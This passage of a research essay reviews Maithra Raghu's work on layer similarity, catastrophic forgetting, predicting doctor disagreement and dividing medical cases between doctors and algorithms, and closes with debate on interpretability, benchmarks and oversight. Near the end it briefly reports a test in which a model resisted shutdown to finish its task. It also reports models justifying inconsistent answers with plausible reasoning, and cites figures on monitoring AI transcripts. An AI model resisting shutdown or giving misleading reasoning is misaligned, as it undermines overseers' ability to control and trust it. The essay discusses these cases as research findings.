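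The layers looked nearly identical because of a small share of the images. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that pictures with blue backgrounds dominated the block in one training run and pictures with white backgrounds in another. Leaving the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison removed the block in all three networks they checked. Penalising the dominant direction during training also removed it, with no loss of accuracy. So a bright square on a CKA heatmap may reflect a few unusual pictures more than any similarity in what the layers do.

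### Do the architectural differences last?

Vision transformers still depended heavily on pretraining a year later. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer could not get a small vision transformer trained from random weights above 75% accuracy on five CIFAR-10 classes, but the same model passed 98% after pretraining (*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, 2022).

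Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, attributes the need for data partly to parameter counts, because the assumptions built into convolutional networks let them use many fewer weights. Parameter counts can't be the whole explanation, since the small transformer that failed when trained from random weights has about 22 million parameters, fewer than most of the ResNets in the same study.

Newer training methods have made the missing assumptions matter less. Isaac Robinson, a researcher at the computer-vision company Roboflow, describes in a talk how vision transformers displaced convolutional designs through large-scale pretraining and "learned inductive biases", meaning useful assumptions that a network learns from data. His talk covers performance and practical use, so it doesn't show whether the layers of today's networks would produce the same heatmaps. The uniformity seems the difference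 most likely to remain, because it depends on skip connections, which are part of the design. Local attention in the early layers and precise location information in the last ones both changed with training in the 2021 experiments, so I expect them to vary between modern models.

### Locating forgetting in the upper layers

The second half of the talks draws on *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. The basic experiment trains a network on five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) and then on the other five. Each task has its own output head, and the two share the rest of the network. A second version uses CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. These groups serve as the labels in both tasks, but the classes within them change, so "aquatic mammals" might mean dolphins in the first task and whales in the second. The network has one head and receives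 no information about which task an image comes from.

In both versions, accuracy on the first task fell sharply once training on the second began. The team looked for the source in three kinds of convolutional network, using several methods:

1. They compared each layer's response to first-task images before and after the second task. CKA stayed high in the lower layers and fell in the upper ones.
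2. They froze the lowest layers after the first task and trained only the rest on the second. Accuracy on the second task barely suffered, so the old lower layers were good enough for both.
3. They trained the whole network on both tasks and then reset some layers to their values from the end of the first. Resetting the highest layers, not counting the head, restored much more first-task accuracy than resetting the same number of lowest layers.

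The reset experiment is the most convincing of these because it directly measures how much of the lost skill comes back. A low CKA score only shows that a layer has changed, and the freezing experiment measures the new task instead of the old one.

The published version, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, adds a comparison of subspaces. The researchers took the *k* directions along which a layer's activations varied most for each set of images, stored them as the columns of two matrices V and U, and computed

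$$\mathrm{SubspaceSim}_k = \frac{1}{k}\lVert V_k^{\top}U_k\rVert_F^2$$

The score is 1 when the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 when they are at right angles. After the second task, the upper layers' representation of first-task images overlapped more with the representation of second-task images than with its earlier form. The team called this "subspace erasure", which may be too strong a term, since an overlap score doesn't show that the information needed for the first task is gone.

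### Why moderately similar tasks interfere most

Two small experiments seemed to contradict each other. In one, a network learned to tell apart two objects, such as a ship and a truck, and then trained on a second pair. It forgot less when the second pair was also objects than when the pair was animals. In the other, the network first learned four classes, two animals and two objects, and then trained on two more classes, either both animals or both objects. This time, forgetting was worse for the old classes that resembled the new ones.

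The team's explanation starts from a simplified network in which everything below the final layer stays fixed after the first task. Training on new images *x′* then changes the output for an old image *x* by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where η is the step size, Θ measures how much the features of the two images overlap, and the last term is large when the network gets the new image wrong. If the new images have nothing in common with the old ones, Θ is near zero and the old outputs stay put. If the new task is the same as the old one, the network already gets it right and there is little to correct. Forgetting needs both overlap and error. As a rough illustration, if overlap is *s* and error is 1 − *s*, their product *s*(1 − *s*) is largest at *s* = 0.5.

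The apparent contradiction goes away if similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals very differently, so both second tasks overlap with the first, and the less similar one does more damage. A network trained on animals and objects together has learned to separate them, so further training on one kind causes less forgetting of the other.

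To test this more directly, the researchers blended the images and labels of the old and new tasks in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. This supports the theory, although blends close to the old task also let the network rehearse that task, which would reduce forgetting even if the theory were wrong.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, Doan, Abbana Bennani and colleagues (2021) conclude instead that forgetting increases as two tasks align. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because their measure is a form of overlap, and in the formula above more overlap also allows more forgetting if the error stays the same.

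In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb and colleagues (2024) found that forgetting peaked at intermediate task similarity only in models with far more parameters than they need to fit the data. In models with barely enough parameters, forgetting decreased as tasks became more similar. The 2020 result therefore seems to hold for large networks, but it doesn't hold for all networks.

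### Remedies

The team examined existing remedies before suggesting any of their own. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here θ* holds the weights after the first task, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the first task depends on weight *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Replay instead mixes some examples from the first task into training on the second. Both methods kept the upper layers more stable, but with replay the two tasks ended up in nearly separate subspaces of those layers, while EWC kept them in shared ones.

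Replay was much more effective than EWC. Ramasesh and colleagues report that on split CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 lost close to 40% of accuracy on the first task with no remedy, 20% with EWC and 5% with replay.

Raghu doesn't specify the "new" methods in her abstracts, but two methods in the 2020 paper are plausible candidates. One is to train only the new head for up to five passes through the data before training the whole network, which reduced forgetting without apparent harm to the new task. The other is to add an "other" category of miscellaneous pictures to the first task, so that the network learns to represent unfamiliar images differently. This also reduced forgetting, but it requires having suitable pictures in advance.

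### Pretraining, scale and language models

The paper by Ramasesh and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Raghu on the earlier study, strongly supports the link between pretraining and forgetting described in the 2022 abstract. They pretrained networks on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images, and repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. A vision transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task. One with 86.7 million weights lost less than half a percent, without any special method to reduce forgetting. On a sequence of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the larger model lost 1.8% per task on average.

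Pretrained ResNets also forgot less as they grew, so this benefit doesn't depend on attention. When the team stopped fine-tuning pretrained ResNets early, so that they only matched ResNets trained from random weights on the first task, the pretrained ones still forgot less. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from being better at the first task. The pretrained ResNets' representations of different classes also overlapped less, as the 2020 theory would predict.

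CIFAR-10 resembles parts of ImageNet-21k, which complicates the result. But larger models also did better on house numbers and clip art, which resemble ImageNet-21k much less, although the trend was less clean for small ResNets.

It is less clear whether larger networks forget less without pretraining. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* found that width made little difference across a roughly tenfold range of parameter counts, and Ramasesh and colleagues saw no clear benefit from enlarging randomly initialized ResNets. But *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports a "surprisingly significant effect" of width.

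Forgetting may not occur mainly near the output in large language models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) measured CKA in open-weight models that had trained on one task after another. Scores in the middle layers fell to between 0.412 and 0.612, and attention patterns changed substantially in the early and middle layers. Substantial change can therefore start in much earlier layers than it did in the 2020 image networks, though the CKA scores alone don't prove that the middle layers cause the forgetting.

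Recent work also casts doubt on describing forgetting as "erasure". *RECALL* (2025), which proposes to reduce forgetting by aligning models' layers and then merging the models, cites earlier evidence that a language model can retain old knowledge it no longer uses.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tested this by training transformers on sequences generated by an artificial grammar, then fine-tuning them on sequences generated without some of its rules. The models quickly stopped producing the old patterns, but the representations behind those patterns deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the slow deterioration to noisy drift in the weights.

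This could reconcile the two sets of findings. In the 2020 experiments, networks typically trained for 30 passes through the data on each task, so they had as much time to change their representation on the second task as they had to build it on the first. Fine-tuning a language model is usually brief compared with pretraining, so it may leave in place a skill that seems to have disappeared from the model's answers.

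## Why understanding matters for reliable use: Raghu's stated views, 2017 to 2026

In her 2017 Google post on SVCCA, Raghu named three failures of neural networks as reasons for researchers to look inside them: forgetting, adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a network misreads them), and mode collapse (when a generative model keeps producing the same few kinds of output). To build more robust systems, she wrote, it is "critically important to be able to interpret these models".

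Raghu's stated reasons varied over the next few years. In the 2018 MIT abstract, she presented better understanding as a way to "continue the successes of deep learning", which is more about progress than safety. In the abstract that NYU published for her talk on 6 March 2020, she called the design of machine-learning systems "laborious, computationally expensive and opaque". She wrote that this sometimes results in "catastrophic failures" and makes it harder for the systems to work with human experts. She gave the Nvidia conference almost the same abstract that year.

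The most direct statement about reliability comes from the RAAIS conference organisers rather than Raghu, though she may well agree with it. In their 2020 profile of her, they called a "strong fundamental understanding and theory" important for running large, reliable AI systems, particularly in medicine.

### From comparing layers to relying on a system

None of these statements explains how comparing layers would make a system reliable. The argument seems to need four steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

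1. **Similarity scores measure something real.** This holds with caveats. CKA could match layers across separately trained networks when SVCCA could not, but a few unusual images can dominate a CKA score.
2. **The scores show how networks learn.** The evidence is good for broad patterns, such as lower layers settling first.
3. **This knowledge helps people build better networks.** Freeze Training and ANIL mostly made training cheaper at similar accuracy. The forgetting experiments come closer to reliability, since they led to two remedies for an actual failure.
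4. **The resulting system fails less often, or its users can tell when it will fail.** Layer comparisons provide little evidence for this. The 2017 post contains no results on adversarial examples or mode collapse. A similarity score also summarises many inputs at once, so it can't warn a doctor that the network has misread one particular photograph.

### Predicting when doctors will disagree

Raghu took a different approach to the problem of individual cases in a talk at O'Reilly's AI conference in San Jose on 12 September 2019. According to the programme entry for *Artificial and human intelligence in healthcare* (Raghu, 2019), she would first question the usual practice of pretraining medical networks on everyday photographs, the subject of *Transfusion*. She would then discuss a gap in the research, since most studies tested the algorithm and the doctors separately, although a hospital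 would use them together.

To combine them well, a hospital needs to know which cases are hard. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues cite a study of 280 patients in which the referring doctor's diagnosis exactly matched the final one in only 12% of cases and differed significantly in 21%. They wanted a model that could predict from a patient's image whether doctors would disagree about it, since patients with such images would benefit most from a second opinion.

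They used photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 (no diabetic retinopathy) to 5. Patients at grade 3 or above need a specialist. Most images had one to three grades, and on more than 20% of images the doctors disagreed about whether to refer the patient. One of the team's measures of disagreement is the chance that two grades drawn at random will differ:

$$U = 1 - \sum_{l} p_l^2$$

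Here *p*ₗ is the share of doctors who chose grade *l*. If two doctors choose grade 2 and a third chooses grade 3, U is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or about 0.44.

The baseline method trains a network to predict the spread of grades and then calculates U from that prediction. The team's method, direct uncertainty prediction, trains a network to predict whether U is high or low directly from the image.

The paper uses a toy example to show why this matters. Each point comes from one of two overlapping bell curves, centred at −1 and 1, and people have to say which. They see the point's position, but the model is given only its distance from zero. People are almost certain that a point at 3 came from the right-hand curve and that a point at −3 came from the left-hand one. A classifier given only the distance has to assign each curve a 50% probability at every point, so it always predicts the maximum disagreement,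 0.5. A model trained on disagreement itself can learn that disagreement at distance 3 is only about 0.005.

More generally, let O be everything the doctors see, *x* the part that the model sees, and Y the grade. For any concave measure of disagreement, including the one above,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid O])\,\big|\,x\,\big]\ \le\ U\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]\big)$$

The direct method estimates the left side, and the baseline estimates the right side. The baseline therefore tends to overstate disagreement when doctors have information that the model lacks. This harms its ranking of patients only because it overstates disagreement more in some cases than in others. Hidden information can't fully explain the direct method's advantage, because the direct method also scored higher, 88.0% against 75.8%, in a test on blurred pictures of house numbers, where the model saw everything relevant.

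The table gives the best AUC for each method on the retinal images. For the last three rows, the team compared individual doctors' grades with a consensus that a group of doctors reached by discussing each image.

| What the model had to predict | Baseline | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' grades are far apart | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| Doctors choose different grades | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Consensus differs from the majority grade | 79.0% | 81.0% |
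| Consensus differs when the majority saw no disease | 81.3% | 84.6% |
| Consensus differs on whether to refer | 85.5% | 86.2% |

Every direct model beat every baseline model on the consensus tests, though most of the gaps were small. Some of the advantage depends on how much work goes into the baseline. On the second task, where the original baseline scored 73.4%, improving it closed about two-thirds of the gap. When the team ranked images by how far doctors' grades were from the consensus, the direct models did about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, while the baseline did as well as one based on about four.

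The best direct models used the features in a classifier's last hidden layer. Those features helped identify risky cases, but nobody had to understand what they meant.

### Dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm

The NYU abstract also promised "better outcomes than either entity alone". The likely evidence for this is a follow-up paper in which Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treated automation as a choice about each case. They sought the split that minimises

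$$\sum_{x\in S} g(x) + \sum_{x\in T} f(x,k_x), \qquad \text{with } \sum_{x\in T} k_x \le B$$

The algorithm handles the cases in S and doctors handle those in T. The algorithm's error on case *x* is *g(x)*, the doctors' error when *k* of them read it is *f(x,k)*, and B is the number of readings doctors have time for. If doctors have time for one reading per patient and the algorithm takes half the patients, two doctors can read each remaining patient's case.

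On retinal images, doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%, but doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of images. The best split of images between doctors and the algorithm reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The team trained two more networks to predict the doctors' errors and the algorithm's errors, and used them to find a group of images, 44% of the total, on which the algorithm made no mistakes. Using only the algorithm's own uncertainty, the team found such a group containing 35% of the images.

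This is fairly good evidence for dividing up cases, but a hospital shouldn't treat the error-free group as perfectly safe, because an algorithm that makes no errors in 1,000 cases could have a true error rate of about 0.3%. The team also simulated the arrangement with grades that doctors had already given, so the study doesn't show how doctors would behave when working with the algorithm. For example, they might trust it too much. The speaker bureau profile *Maithra Raghu, PhD* (Thermal Speakers) describes a project in which doctors reviewed cases with an AI tool, but gives no results. It also traces her interest in such tools to her own experience as a patient.

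### Systems over models: the 2026 interview

In April 2026 Raghu discussed reliability on the podcast Pioneers of AI, whose website has an automatic transcript. By then she was running Samaya AI, and most of the questions were about finance, jobs and her career.

Her approach to accuracy was "systems over models". She pointed out that a self-driving car is a system of many components, not a single model. Samaya's system includes small language models trained for particular financial tasks, which she said help with errors that larger models keep making.

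Raghu was sceptical of benchmarks. Financial benchmarks tend to use precise questions with one numerical answer, while investors ask vague questions that may have several partly right answers. Samaya therefore built Criteria Eval, which grades an answer by how many points on a rubric it covers. This is closer to the work investors do, but the grade depends on who writes the rubric, and an answer could cover every point and still have a bad conclusion.

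Raghu also expects better AI to require more people. She said agents will soon work overnight, much as researchers leave models training, and someone has to set up the task well and judge the results in the morning. Samaya's agents research an investor's thesis and suggest changes to a portfolio, but don't yet carry out the decision by themselves.

Raghu wasn't asked about hidden layers and didn't mention them, so this isn't evidence that she has changed her mind about them. She said that Samaya's system should show its reasoning. In its Causal World Models project, Samaya tries to trace how a broad trend affects particular companies, with sources for each link. This could help an investor check a conclusion, but it is a different kind of explanation from an analysis of the network itself.

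Raghu wants the system to give two investors opposite answers if they have different views and frameworks, which could make its reliability harder to judge. The goal is reasonable in a market where informed people disagree, but it could also leave investors with well-sourced support for what they already believe.

Raghu also has a commercial interest in these arguments, because Samaya sells this kind of system. In a 2025 profile, she credited Samaya's specialised models with reducing the risk of false information, but the profile gives no error rates. Her claims about small models may be right, but they have much less public evidence than her medical research does.

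### Can anyone understand a trained network well enough?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording doubt that trained networks can be described briefly enough for people to grasp. People can understand the code that defines a network that learns to recognise objects, which can be fewer than 100 lines, but after training the network's knowledge is spread over millions of weights. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. They expect object recognition to be more like Go, because a network has to learn a great many facts about a complicated world. Researchers had found it hard to compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

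Raghu could best reply that her research doesn't need a complete description. SVCCA, for example, helped compress layers without showing what any of their directions meant. Many of her findings are also about training and architecture, which Lillicrap and Kording consider the understandable part. But they also wrote that existing methods were far from useful for improving networks' performance. ANIL is at best a partial counterexample, because its main benefit was speed.

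Their objection is stronger on reliability. A summary of a network can be accurate overall but leave out the rare case that harms a patient. They concede that people may eventually learn to understand networks trained on ImageNet.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of AI models, has similar doubts about language models. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he no longer expected such research to reveal deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking. As an example of how easily researchers can misread a result, he described a well-known experiment that edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to have changed a stored fact, since the model even gave directions to Rome. But when later researchers mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome", so the edit had probably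 drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it.

Reading a model's written reasoning sometimes explains a failure better than looking inside the model. When a model resisted being shut down in a test, Nanda's team read its reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its assigned task. They told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, and the resistance disappeared. But written reasoning can also mislead. Nanda described models that gave inconsistent answers when researchers reversed the order of a comparison, and justified each answer with a plausible argument. Samaya's chains of cause and effect could have the same weakness, so an investor would still need to check the sources.

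Nanda still thinks a moderately reliable way to detect deception would be very useful as one safeguard among several. The same argument is probably the best defence of Raghu's earlier position. She called interpretation critically important, but she didn't claim it would be enough by itself.

### Do benchmarks mislead, and will people stay in the loop?

In the interview, Raghu said that "progress on benchmarks does not translate to progress in the real world". Recent evidence supports a weaker version of this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured AI progress for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They also tested work that is harder to score. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed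 for them useful, and models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, the forecasts were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam still calls the real-world results impressive. Progress on benchmarks seems to carry over to real work, but much less than the scores suggest.

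Anthropic's own figures make it hard to argue that nothing carries over. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how much AI contributes to AI research and how well people oversee it. According to a Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Claude models made these ratings, so the exact share is uncertain, but rating error alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

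Raghu's prediction that better AI will need more people fits less well with the figures on oversight. Anthropic's automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but AI already does most of the checking, and only about 50 transcripts reach a human reviewer. Raghu's own 2019 formula also suggests a larger role for AI, because the best split gives an algorithm more of the cases as its errors fall.

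Her best reply is that if agents do 100 times as much work and people check a tenth of the share they used to, people still have ten times as much to check. She was also talking about setting goals and supplying judgment, which Anthropic's monitoring figures don't measure, and METR's results suggest that models still lag in judgment. But her prediction depends on that lag lasting, because companies could hand much of the guiding to AI too if models learn to judge open-ended work as well as they now write code.
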